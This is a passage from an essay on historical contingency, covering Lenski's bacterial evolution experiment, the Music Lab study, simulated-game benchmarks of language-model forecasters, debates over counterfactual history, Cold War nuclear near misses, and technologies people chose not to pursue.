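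Such examples show that convergence happens, but not how often. To find the rate, biologists would also have to count the lineages that had the same opportunity but evolved a different solution or none. Blount and colleagues give the example of woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur. Both dig grubs out of dead wood, but they inherited different anatomy, so woodpeckers evolved to use their beaks and the aye-aye a finger. They count as convergent in their way of life but not in their anatomy.

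### Twelve populations from one ancestor

Bacteria breed fast enough for a small version of Gould's experiment. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone and gave each its own flask of dilute glucose. Every day researchers move 1% of each population into a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold in between six and seven generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample that they can later revive. According to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025), the bacteria have reached 82,000 generations. The same number of human generations, at 25 years each, would take about two million years.

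The populations in the flasks had the same ancestor, food and temperature, so differences between them came from chance, mainly from which mutations arose and in what order. The table shows how many populations underwent each change.

| Change | Populations (out of 12) |
|---|---|
| Higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells | 12 |
| Two or more lineages living side by side for long periods | 9 |
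| A much higher mutation rate | 6 |
| Growth on citrate in the presence of oxygen | 1 |

The mutations repeated less than their effects did. Many of the same genes changed in several populations, but rarely at the same point in the gene. Blount and colleagues add that populations with nearly equal fitness on glucose differed considerably on other foods. Populations that look alike under present conditions may therefore respond differently when conditions change, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

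### The flask that turned cloudy

The solution in the flasks also contains citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and biologists use this inability to identify the species. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the 12 populations fed on the citrate. In 2003, one flask turned cloudy because some of its bacteria had begun to eat citrate and the population had grown several times larger.

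The change might have needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any flask at any time, or it might have needed earlier mutations that only this population had. Zachary Blount, then Lenski's student, saw that he could test these explanations by replaying evolution from frozen samples. If one rare mutation was enough, replays from early and late samples should produce citrate users equally often. If earlier mutations were also needed, replays from late samples should produce citrate users more often.

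The team restarted the population from 16 points in its past and replayed its evolution thousands of times. Citrate users rarely evolved again, and only in replays that started from generation 20,000 or later. The researchers found none among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. At least one earlier mutation must therefore have made the later change more likely.

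*E. coli* already has a gene for carrying citrate into the cell, but normally uses it only without oxygen. Genetic work showed that a copying error had placed a second copy of the gene next to a switch that is on when oxygen is present, which let the bacteria take in citrate under those conditions. In the original ancestor this ability would have been slightly useful, but bacteria with it would have lost out to others with much more useful mutations for growing on glucose. After some of those glucose mutations had spread, the ability became harmful. Further mutations made it slightly useful again, and by then no strong competitors were taking over the flask, so the weak citrate users survived long enough to improve.

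A forecaster would have had little chance of predicting that the bacteria would evolve to eat citrate. The preparatory mutations did not themselves give them this ability, so a biologist who looked only at what the population could do at generation 25,000 would have seen nothing unusual. Someone who had kept a single flask, picked at random, would have had an 11 in 12 chance of missing the change. Even 12 flasks give only a rough estimate of how likely it was, because one success in 12 is compatible with a true chance from about 0.2% to 38%.

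Conway Morris accepts that the citrate result was an accident but calls it "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can already use citrate, and wild *E. coli* sometimes acquire the ability from other bacteria on small loops of DNA called plasmids. This is a good reply if the question is whether some microbe will come to use an abundant food, but it doesn't help predict what will happen in one particular flask.

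Scott Minnich and Carolyn Hovde, microbiologists at the University of Idaho, have challenged the result on other grounds. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), they note that no other population in Lenski's experiment has evolved the ability to use citrate since the first did. Their group also selected directly for bacteria that could live on citrate and obtained dozens within 100 generations. This faster result shows that the outcome depended on the conditions as well as on the ancestor. Where citrate is almost the only food, bacteria that can use it even slightly have a large advantage. In Lenski's flasks, such bacteria had to compete with others that were growing well on glucose. The replays still show that, under Lenski's conditions, the population's history affected how likely it was to evolve citrate use.

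Researchers also replayed a contest between two lineages in another of the 12 populations. The one that grew more slowly early on had eventually driven out the other. When they restarted the contest from frozen samples, the slower lineage again tended to win, because its earlier mutations left it more room for large improvements. The result was thus fairly predictable, but only the replays revealed which lineage had better prospects. A forecast based on early growth rates would have picked the wrong one.

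### How long the effects of history last

Other experiments start with populations that already have different histories and test whether a new environment makes them alike. Michael Travisano and colleagues took bacteria from each of Lenski's 12 populations after 2,000 generations, founded three new populations from each, and fed them maltose, a different sugar. At first some grew much better on it than others. After another 1,000 generations they grew almost equally well, so adaptation had removed most of the effect of their different histories.

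Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species, including viruses, bacteria and multicellular organisms. Populations that started out identical usually improved to a similar degree, but differed more in the traits behind the improvement, and most in their genes. Traits sometimes diverged sharply, as when five initially identical populations of algae evolved in air rich in carbon dioxide and adapted in two very different ways. Populations converged less the longer they had been apart and the more their earlier environments had differed.

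*Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* gives a reason why history can have such a lasting effect. The effect of a mutation often depends on which others are already present, so an early accident can make a later mutation useful, useless or harmful, and the order of mutations can change the outcome. Inventions interact in a similar way, as when a better battery is more useful to a society that already has electric cars.

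*Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* (2026), which followed two distantly related yeasts for 10,000 generations, supports the same pattern. In such experiments, fitness typically rises along a repeatable curve, fast at first and then more slowly, while the exact mutations are unpredictable. Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025), in *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, report that past evolution can also restrict how many different forms of *E. coli* arise later.

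Viruses with very small genomes are a partial exception. *Full-length genomes evolve in parallel in a long-term evolution experiment* (2026) studied φX174, a virus that infects bacteria, and found that some complete genomes had arisen independently in more than one line. Exact repetition is less surprising in a small genome because fewer mutations are possible. But the repeated genomes never became the most common type in any line where they appeared.

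### Hit songs in separate worlds

People, unlike bacteria, copy one another's choices. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, then at Columbia University, published an experiment called Music Lab that tested whether this copying makes success unpredictable. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download any of 48 songs by unknown bands.

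Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers used this independent group's downloads to measure each song's quality, meaning its appeal to people who were not influencing one another. They assigned everyone else at random to one of eight worlds, where participants also saw how often earlier members of the same world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds had the same songs and began with no downloads, so their charts could differ only by chance.

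The download counts made success more unequal, because popular songs became more popular than in the independent group and unpopular songs became less popular. They also made success harder to predict, since different songs rose to the top in different worlds. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th of 48 for quality, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. In a second version, the researchers made the counts more noticeable by listing the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid, and both inequality and unpredictability increased.

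Quality still affected how songs did. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. A song in the top five for quality had about an even chance of finishing in the top five in a given world. A record company that knew the quality of every song would therefore have picked hits better than chance, but still missed many of them.

Music Lab resembles the Pólya urn in that early luck reinforces itself, but quality gives some songs better odds. As in Arthur's model of competing technologies, a critic who saw only the world where "Lockdown" came first might have credited the song's quality.

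Salganik and Watts later tested whether false popularity could last. They let a chart develop and then inverted it for some new groups of participants, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false ranking became partly real, because people downloaded what they thought others liked. The very best songs eventually recovered. The effects of early accidents can therefore last a long time without being permanent, and large differences in quality are the most likely to overcome them.

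### Political parties that swapped sides

Michael Macy and colleagues at Cornell used the same method in 2019 to study why Democrats and Republicans disagree about so many unrelated things. In two experiments with 4,581 participants, they asked supporters of both parties about issues on which neither party had an established position. The issues included whether companies should use AI to detect blackmail in email and whether great books appeal to people everywhere.

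Some participants answered without knowing what anyone else thought. The others were split into separate worlds and could see which party's supporters had tended to agree with each statement so far in their world. This information widened the gap between the parties, but a position that Democrats favoured in one world was sometimes the Republican position in another, depending largely on what the first few people happened to say.

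An observer of all the worlds could have predicted that the parties would divide, but could not have reliably predicted which party would take which side. Someone who saw only one world might have explained the division by the parties' deeper values, and Macy and colleagues suggest that some explanations of real partisan disagreement are of this kind. They deliberately chose obscure issues, so the experiment is weaker evidence about taxes or trade unions, where many voters have something to gain or lose whatever their party says.

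### Scoring counterfactuals in simulated worlds

Researchers have also rerun strategy games, which include wars, governments and technology and so resemble history as a whole more closely than songs or opinions do. Games also let researchers check claims about what would have happened if, for example, a ruler had chosen peace. They can go back to that point in the simulation, change the choice and see the result.

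IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, adopted this idea for a programme called FOCUS. Intelligence agencies often draw lessons from failures by deciding that a different method would have worked. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there was little research on how accurate such judgements were, so analysts had little evidence that they were learning the right lessons. In 2017 the agency proposed to have forecasters read reports of computer-played games of Civilization, a strategy series in which rival peoples build cities, develop technologies and fight. The forecasters would predict what would have happened after some change, and their predictions would be scored by rerunning the games.

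Hundreds of people made predictions for FOCUS. One team, described in Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, included the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers and some of the most accurate forecasters from their earlier work on world politics. IARPA credits the programme with improving analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary gives no scores, so the size of any improvement is unclear.

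*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a later project with AI forecasters, gives more detailed results. It used Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization. The researchers started eight games, each with five computer-controlled civilisations, and paused them at turn 60. They then continued each game 1,000 times to turn 210, with different random events each time. If a civilisation captured a certain city in 300 of the 1,000 continuations, the probability of that capture was about 30%. With 1,000 runs, the error in such an estimate is usually less than three percentage points.

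The researchers gave 24 language models a written report on each game's first 60 turns and asked for probabilities of later events. They scored each forecast by squaring its difference from the true probability. A forecast of 60% for an event with a true probability of 30% scores 0.3², or 0.09, and a perfect forecast scores 0. On 750 questions about events that were neither very likely nor very unlikely, the models averaged 0.141, a typical error of about 38 percentage points. The best model scored 0.103, or about 32 points.

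A simple base rate did better than all of them. For each question, the researchers used the average probability of the same kind of event in the other games as the forecast, without looking at the game in question. This scored 0.074, a typical error of about 27 points. The base rate had the advantage of drawing on thousands of completed games that the models never saw, so the result shows how much data from other runs can improve a forecast. By turn 60 hardly anyone had captured a city or finished a great monument, so the detailed record of one game's early history contained little evidence of what usually came next compared with the other games.

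The models did better in a simulated city with no players, where 17 of the 24 beat the base rate on similar questions. The city has no rival powers to start wars with one another, which may make its past a better guide to its future.

### What separated good forecasts from poor ones

Lee and colleagues also told the models one true fact about what happened after turn 60 and let them revise their forecasts. When the fact made a real difference, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved them too far or not far enough, and on average the revised forecasts were no better than the originals. The errors in their original forecasts were a larger problem. After revising, the models scored 0.119 on average, while a forecaster who knew the correct original probabilities but ignored the new fact would have scored a better 0.015.

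Judging how an event would change history requires a good estimate of what would have happened without it. A historian may be right that a leader's death made war more likely but still badly misjudge how likely war was, because their estimate of the chance of war without the death was wrong.

Understanding the mechanism can give a forecast a better starting point. In a simulated epidemic, the models estimated future infections with and without a vaccination campaign. All 23 models that answered every vaccination question did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But when forecasting the epidemic without vaccination, only 7 of 24 did better than a standard set of epidemic equations that used only figures from the report the models had read, so most models failed to make full use of the information they had.

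An earlier version of the project came closer to the historian's kind of counterfactual. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) copied saved Freeciv games, changed one civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 pieces of gold, and played on. All nine models tested made better forecasts of the altered game, on average, when they were told about the change. But in a separate check on one model, Claude Opus 4.5, the forecasts were much worse when it was told about the republic. Ten human volunteers forecast quantities in two unaltered games and did no better as a group than if they had spread the probability evenly over all the options, but ten people are too few to say much about human ability.

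Rapid growth was particularly hard to forecast. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models gave better estimates of quantities such as a civilisation's wealth 30 turns ahead, but worse ones 210 turns ahead. The more capable models detected accelerating growth and projected it further, so their errors were larger when a war or collapse ended it. The same happened with real hyperinflation data. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, one model's output mentioned that a currency reform might stop the rise, but its central estimates still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high.

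The later study, which used 1,000 continuations of each game, did not find this reversal in Freeciv. More capable models did better at every distance up to 150 turns, and the models' high estimates were more often too low than too high. In about 56% of cases 150 turns ahead, the true figure exceeded a level that it should have passed at most 25% of the time. Both findings could hold if most forecasts underestimate growth while a few greatly overestimate it, because the scoring method penalises large errors more than small ones. In either case, the models could extend a trend but misjudged how widely its possible continuations would vary.

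### How far flasks, charts and games resemble history

All these experiments keep the rules fixed from one run to the next, and most keep the surroundings fixed too, which probably makes their results more repeatable than history. The 12 populations of bacteria improved in similar ways partly because they faced the same glucose every day for decades. No human society has had such a stable environment, and societies change one another's environments through trade, conquest and imitation.

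Blount and colleagues also note that natural selection pushes separate populations towards whatever works best, and they see no clear equivalent in human history. Competition between firms or armies may have a similar effect, since those that ignore a much better method risk ruin. But a state can survive for centuries with poor institutions if its neighbours are no better or too far away to threaten it.

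The outcome also depends on the number of attempts. Each of Lenski's populations went through billions of mutations, enough for every common single mutation to occur many times. An improvement that needed only one of them was therefore almost certain to appear, while one that needed a particular combination could take tens of thousands of generations or never appear. Inventions may be similar. An invention that many people are able and eager to make probably does not depend on any one of them, as cases of simultaneous invention suggest, but one that needs an unusual sequence of earlier discoveries may depend heavily on accident.

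Music Lab is closer to human history because its participants influenced one another, but it was a small and artificial market. The participants were mostly teenagers choosing free songs by bands they had never heard of, with no advertising, radio or friends to guide them. Buyers of a tractor or a machine tool can measure its performance and lose money if they choose badly, so quality should matter more. Where buyers mainly want whatever others are using, as with telephones or software, early luck may matter at least as much as it did in the experiment.

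Strategy games include more of what historians study, but their designers decided in advance what could happen. Freeciv has a fixed list of technologies, and each becomes available once a civilisation has the ones that lead to it. Every civilisation that survives and keeps up its research will move through the same list, however many times researchers restart the game. This makes the number of technologies a civilisation will have one of the easier things to forecast, but it can't show whether real societies would have invented the same things in a second run, because Freeciv's programmers wrote the list.

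## Historical case studies of events and technologies that did not happen

Historians cannot rerun a war or an invention, so they use documents to argue about what else could have happened. Their best case studies show that people came close to a different outcome, or had the means to build something and did not. These cases are good evidence of what could have happened within days or years, but much weaker evidence of what would have followed over decades. Sociologists have also collected hundreds of discoveries that several people made independently, which suggests that many inventions did not depend on the people credited with them.

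### Tests for a plausible counterfactual

The usual tests for these arguments come from a psychologist and a political scientist, Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*:

- Clarity: the historian states exactly what changes and what result should follow.
- Logical consistency: the principles that connect the change to the result fit one another and do not rule out the change itself.
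- Minimal rewriting: the change disturbs as few well-established facts as possible.
- Theoretical consistency: the connecting principles agree with accepted theory.
- Statistical consistency: they also agree with known statistical regularities.
- Projectability: the same principles have consequences that researchers can check in other cases, and they pass the check.

Robert Fogel's work on American railways contains an inconsistency that is easy to miss. Fogel calculated that the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways. He supported this partly by arguing that engineers would have had a stronger reason to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society able to build cars that early would also have been able to build railways. This objection removes the supporting point but does not affect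 Fogel's main comparison between the cost of moving goods by rail and by water or wagon.

A counterfactual should rewrite as little history as possible, because people's behaviour becomes harder to predict the further we move them from circumstances we know. In *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2000) considers how the Cold War might have gone without Ronald Reagan as president. Moving John Hinckley's bullet a few millimetres in 1981, so that it kills Reagan, is more plausible than inventing a string of events that makes him lose the 1980 election. A change that looks small can also require large ones. Some historians have argued that public health measures could have greatly reduced deaths from the Black Death. But fourteenth-century towns would have needed the idea that people can stop a disease from spreading, and the power to halt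 trade over the objections of rich merchants.

Documents are the best evidence that a decision could have gone another way, but Niall Ferguson's rule, which admits only alternatives that people recorded at the time, goes too far. Lebow objects that the rule would exclude accidents, impulses and oversights, such as the car crash that nearly killed Hitler in 1930. He also points out that Ferguson breaks it. In his book on the First World War, Ferguson argues that a larger German army might have prevented the war, although the German chancellor never seriously considered paying for one and Ferguson calls the spending "politically impossible".

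Even a well-documented starting point supports only a short chain of consequences. If each step has a 50% chance of following from the one before, a five-step chain has a probability of about 3% and an eight-step chain about 0.4%. Lebow's example is a story in which Mozart lives to 65 and founds a style that holds romanticism in check, which weakens nationalism enough to prevent both world wars. These probabilities are for a single route, and where several routes lead to the same kind of outcome, their probabilities add up.

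A hypothetical change to history also has side effects. Suppose Richard Nixon had won the close election of 1960. One might argue that he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, because he was more hawkish than John F. Kennedy. For the same reason, he might have sent American forces to rescue the failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and then there would have been no communist Cuba to receive the missiles.

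Virmajoki, in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020), thinks the demand for logical consistency is too strict. If the number of bacteria in a culture doubles every hour from 1,000, there cannot be 8,000 after two hours. We can still say that if there had been 8,000, there would have been 16,000 an hour later. This reasoning is fair when the aim is to explain how one thing depends on another. A forecaster who wants to know what could have happened needs the stricter test, because it rules out impossible starting points.

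### Richard Evans's objections and the replies

Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany, considers most counterfactual history useless for understanding the past. Evans (2014), in *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!*, reviews Lebow's book of the same title, which imagines a world without the First World War. He complains that such writers rely on chance to get started and then become "rigidly determinist", treating everything that follows as inevitable. He finds the method arbitrary, because Lebow derives contradictory worlds from the same event, and thinks wishful thinking guides most of the results. The historian Gavriel Rosenfeld (2014), in *Whither 'What If' History?*, groups Evans's complaints under plausibility, politicization and popularity, and calls the critique perceptive but flawed.

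Evans's more important objection is that chance decides what happens to individuals, including the archduke, but matters far less to the wider situation. Balkan nationalism had already brought Austria and Russia to the brink of war in the winter of 1912–13, and the conflict between Austria and Serbia would have continued if the archduke had lived.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *What If Counterfactuals Never Existed?*, agrees with much of Evans's criticism of counterfactual history. Some counterfactuals contradict what we know of the period, some depend on very long chains of causes, and some change so much that nobody can say what would follow, as when a writer gives Nazi Germany mobile phones. But Sunstein argues that historians cannot avoid counterfactuals, because to call something a necessary cause of an event is to claim that the event would not have happened without it. Evans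 uses them too, suggesting, for instance, that with more skilful manoeuvring by men like General Schleicher, the army, rather than Hitler, might have ended up running Germany.

Evans replies that historians first establish causes from the evidence and only then draw counterfactual conclusions. The philosopher Daniel Nolan, in *The Possibilities of History*, doubts that historians reason so neatly in that order. He also distinguishes two kinds of alternative history that the debate tends to conflate, which resolves much of the disagreement. Historians need short-range alternatives to explain, for example, why a general war broke out in 1914 and not during the Agadir crisis of 1911. Long, detailed alternative histories are marginal to their work, as Evans says.

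The remaining disagreement is about particular cases. Lebow (2009), in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, argues that war came in 1914 because three largely independent chains of causes met, changing the outlook of leaders in Vienna, Berlin and St Petersburg at about the same time. He thinks the July crisis might not have led to war if the Austrian and German changes had come as little as two years apart. If Europe had avoided war in 1914, he gives it at least an even chance of another decade of peace.

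The Balkan crisis that Evans cites supports both men, because it shows that the tension was lasting but ended without a general war, as the Agadir crisis had. If each such crisis had a 30% chance of starting a general war, the chance of at least one in five crises would be 83%, although each crisis by itself would probably have passed without one. At 10% per crisis, the chance would be 41%. There would have been strong grounds for predicting a great war within a generation in the first case and weak grounds in the second, and we cannot determine from any archive which probability is right.

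### Two nuclear near misses

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers located the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. It was very hot on board, the batteries were running down, and the crew had no contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on the submarine, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, calmed him down, and B-59 surfaced.

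The alternative history in this account requires only a small change, because Arkhipov could have sailed on one of the brigade's other three submarines. But the evidence is mostly what participants remembered in old age, and they disagree. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, doubted that Savitsky would have fired. In his own 1997 account, Arkhipov placed the danger after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low and fired close to it, and a captain who believed he was under attack might have dived and shot back. The popular story that three officers had to agree before firing also seems to come from recollection rather than a written order.

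Even if the crew had fired the torpedo, the United States might not have replied with nuclear weapons. If, without Arkhipov, there was a one in five chance that the crew would have fired, and then an even chance of American nuclear retaliation, the probability of a nuclear exchange was 10%. These figures are only illustrative, but estimating the risk requires both probabilities, and accounts that credit Arkhipov with saving the world usually leave out the probability of retaliation.

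In one of Lebow's scenarios, Kennedy invades Cuba. Soviet troops there had short-range nuclear missiles that the Americans did not know about, and Lebow writes that they had authority to use them against an invasion. But Soviet documents show that Moscow forbade any use without its approval as the crisis reached its height. A local commander under attack might have disobeyed, but that adds another uncertain step to the scenario.

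In the other famous case, shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later said he had been only about half sure. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. Ground radar had detected nothing. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

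Petrov, an engineer by training, believed that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers, would have reported an attack. If he was right, a warning would have gone up the chain of command had one of them been on duty. Sceptics, including the Russian government in a 2006 statement, reply that nobody would have launched missiles because of a warning from one officer or one system, since the rules required confirmation from other sources and radar would have shown within minutes that no missiles were coming. Others note that the alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, when the leadership feared a surprise attack and would have had only minutes to decide.

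On this evidence, the submarine incident came closer to disaster than the one at the warning centre. Savitsky had a nuclear weapon within reach and was out of contact with his superiors, so only the men on board could overrule him, whereas Petrov's superiors had further checks to make. Both incidents suggest that the risk of nuclear war was concentrated in a few tense periods, but they do not provide a better estimate than the 1.2% a year derived from 81 years without nuclear war.

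### Technologies that people held back from

Several researchers have collected technologies that people could have developed but did not, mostly to learn whether people could also hold back dangerous AI. Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that slowing a technology down is more ordinary than it sounds. Her examples include nuclear energy, much medical research, human genetics, recreational drugs and geoengineering, according to Andy Matuschak's notes on the piece. Maas (2022) adds military and engineering projects in *Paths Untaken*, published on Verfassungsblog, such as nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and OGAS, a Soviet plan for a national computer network. Maas has also assembled a longer list of about 160 candidates, many of which still need investigation.

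The main difficulty is telling whether a technology was passed up out of restraint or because its prospects were poor. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* includes only cases in which someone could have expected a substantial gain from a technology but passed it up because it would have harmed others. A company that drops a product because it would lose money does not count.

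Many candidates are doubtful by that standard. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States to culture, arguing that buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Electric cars were a real option, since American makers built 1,575 of them in 1900 against 936 petrol cars. But a kilogram of petrol held several hundred times as much energy as a kilogram of lead battery, a large advantage even after accounting for inefficient engines. Drivers who wanted to tour the countryside therefore had a practical reason to buy petrol cars, regardless of any association with masculinity.

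Nuclear power is a harder case because restraint and economics are difficult to separate. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that some countries have given up between $1 billion and $10 billion and between 1,000 and 10,000 lives a year by building too few reactors. In some places, opposition clearly decided the matter. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country soon closed its last reactors. Without the disaster, the vote would probably not have taken place when it did, and might have gone the other way.

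In the United States, economics explains more. Utilities cancelled over a hundred planned nuclear reactors, many of them before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, as growth in electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. But regulation clearly contributed to high construction costs. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes a tenfold increase in the cost of building an American plant to safety oversight. That estimate is probably too high, because poor management and falling productivity on building sites also raised costs.

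Restraint can also keep a technology expensive, because engineers usually learn to build it more cheaply as they build more of it. If each doubling of total construction cuts the cost by 20%, three doublings cut it to 0.8³, or about half. A country that stops three doublings early will pay about twice as much for its reactors as it might have, and an economist who looks only at the price may conclude that nuclear power never had a future there.

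France and South Korea show that a large nuclear programme was technically and financially possible for a determined state. France had little coal or oil, and after the 1973 oil crisis its state-owned utility built more than 50 reactors, which came to supply about 70% of the country's electricity. Jessica Lovering and colleagues reported in 2016 that construction costs fell in South Korea but rose steeply in the United States. It is less certain that the United States, with its cheap coal and many private utilities, could have carried out such a programme.

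Human challenge trials of Covid-19 vaccines are a better example of restraint. In an ordinary trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait for some participants to catch the disease. In a challenge trial, they deliberately infect a small number of volunteers, which is much quicker. Researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials with 25 pathogens between 1970 and 2018. Campaigners proposed them for Covid-19 early in 2020, and tens of thousands of people offered to take part. But researchers did not infect the first volunteers until 2021, after regulators had authorised several vaccines.

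AI Impacts estimates that earlier challenge trials might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. It attributes the delay to ethics boards' incentives. People blame a board if someone dies in a study it approved, but hardly anyone blames it for deaths that a study it forbade would have prevented.

Challenge trials are small, so cost does not explain the delay. But vaccine makers had little to gain from being a month earlier, since demand was not about to disappear. AI Impacts considers this its biggest reason for doubt about all its cases. The benefit to society was enormous, but it is unclear whether anyone able to act could have collected much of it, and therefore how strong a temptation they resisted. The benefit may also be smaller than estimated, because scientists needed months to prepare a safe strain of the virus for infecting volunteers,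 and factories could not yet make many doses in 2020. Challenge trials were possible, but it is uncertain how much they would have changed the pandemic.

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles high into the atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that the benefits could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of this century, and that the cost would be a thousandth of that. Governments have had little reason to deploy it so far because the worst of the warming lies ahead, but the shortage of research has a different explanation. Climate scientists treated the subject as taboo until 2006. After a leading journal broke the taboo, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. Opponents have since blocked even small experiments, partly on the grounds that nobody has shown the method to be safe.

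Past projects were easier to stop when they needed many years of work before they earned anything, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. Maas thinks these conditions are weak or missing for AI, so restraint may not be easy to repeat.

### Inventions that could have come earlier or looked different

More often the open question is when an invention arrives and what form it takes. Weavers passed the shuttle through the threads by hand for about five thousand years before John Kay introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. It let one weaver work faster and make wider cloth, and it was made of wood and cord, so a carpenter could have built one in ancient Rome. English investors long avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

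*King Kong and Cold Fusion* (2006), by the economic historian Joel Mokyr, examines such counterfactuals and distinguishes knowledge of how nature behaves from instructions for making or doing something. Every set of instructions depends on some knowledge of nature, but the amount varies greatly. Weavers already had almost all the knowledge needed for the flying shuttle, so its date depended largely on when someone had the idea. No one could have built a nuclear reactor before physicists discovered fission in 1938. The state of knowledge therefore sets the earliest possible date for an invention, but a simple invention may appear thousands of years after that date.

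The best-known dispute about the form a technology took concerns the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes and his partners developed the QWERTY layout in the 1870s. In 1985 the economist Paul David argued that it won through the kind of feedback that W. Brian Arthur described. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. By the 1890s the market had settled on it. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a layout that put the most common letters under the strongest fingers. David reported US Navy experiments in which typists' increased speed on Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining them within ten days of full-time work. Hardly anyone switched, and David presented QWERTY as an inferior standard that survived because of its early lead.

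Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was poor. The Navy had not compared properly matched groups, and Dvorak was one of its efficiency experts at the time. In a better-controlled test for the US government in 1956, typists who switched to Dvorak needed about 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. With further practice, they improved less than a group that had stayed with QWERTY. Later studies found that Dvorak had an advantage of a few per cent. Liebowitz and Margolis also found that many rival machines had competed with QWERTY in the 1880s and 1890s, so it had not won by default.

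Liebowitz and Margolis make the more convincing case about whether switching to Dvorak's layout was worthwhile. If it is only slightly faster than QWERTY, most typists were right not to retrain. But their evidence does not show that QWERTY had to win. Many layouts are about equally good, and QWERTY gained an early lead that nobody had enough reason to overturn. A forecaster in 1880 might reasonably have predicted that typists would settle on one standard layout, but could not have worked out which one.

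People argued fiercely about the keyboard because, if markets can settle permanently on bad products, governments have a reason to intervene. *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, published in Technology's Stories, distinguishes between using counterfactuals to find causes and using them to criticise existing arrangements. Evans's warning about wishful thinking applies most to the second use, and David's critics thought the keyboard story had spread because it suited people who distrusted markets.

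### Simultaneous invention

The economist Matt Clancy gives arguments for and against the view that technology could have developed differently. Technologies combine earlier ones, so the number of possible technologies is vast, and inventors have explored them haphazardly. But only a small share may be useful, and human inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead. If inventors usually find the same useful technologies, several people should often invent the same one independently.

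In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, the telegraph and the theory of natural selection. They concluded that an invention becomes close to inevitable once its parts exist and enough able people are looking for it. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported 264 such cases. He argued that even discoveries made by one person would often have been made by someone else, because researchers tend to abandon a project when they read that another researcher has finished it.

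These lists are strong evidence that particular inventors were replaceable. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so if Bell had died in 1875, the telephone would hardly have been delayed. The lists are weaker evidence that inventions arrive at a set time. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and three botanists independently arrived at them in 1900. Others would evidently have found the laws without Mendel, but biologists had gone 34 years without the benefit of them. Critics also object that the lists often treat different things as the same invention. Several men built steamboats, for example, but their boats differed in design and in whether they could make money.

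The larger problem is that a list of simultaneous inventions cannot include inventions that nobody made. In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered the analogy of 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Several people reach for some apples, and nobody reaches for others. The number of people reaching for each apple follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one, and the table compares this distribution with Merton's cases.

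| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Price's apples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 368 |
| 1 | not counted | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

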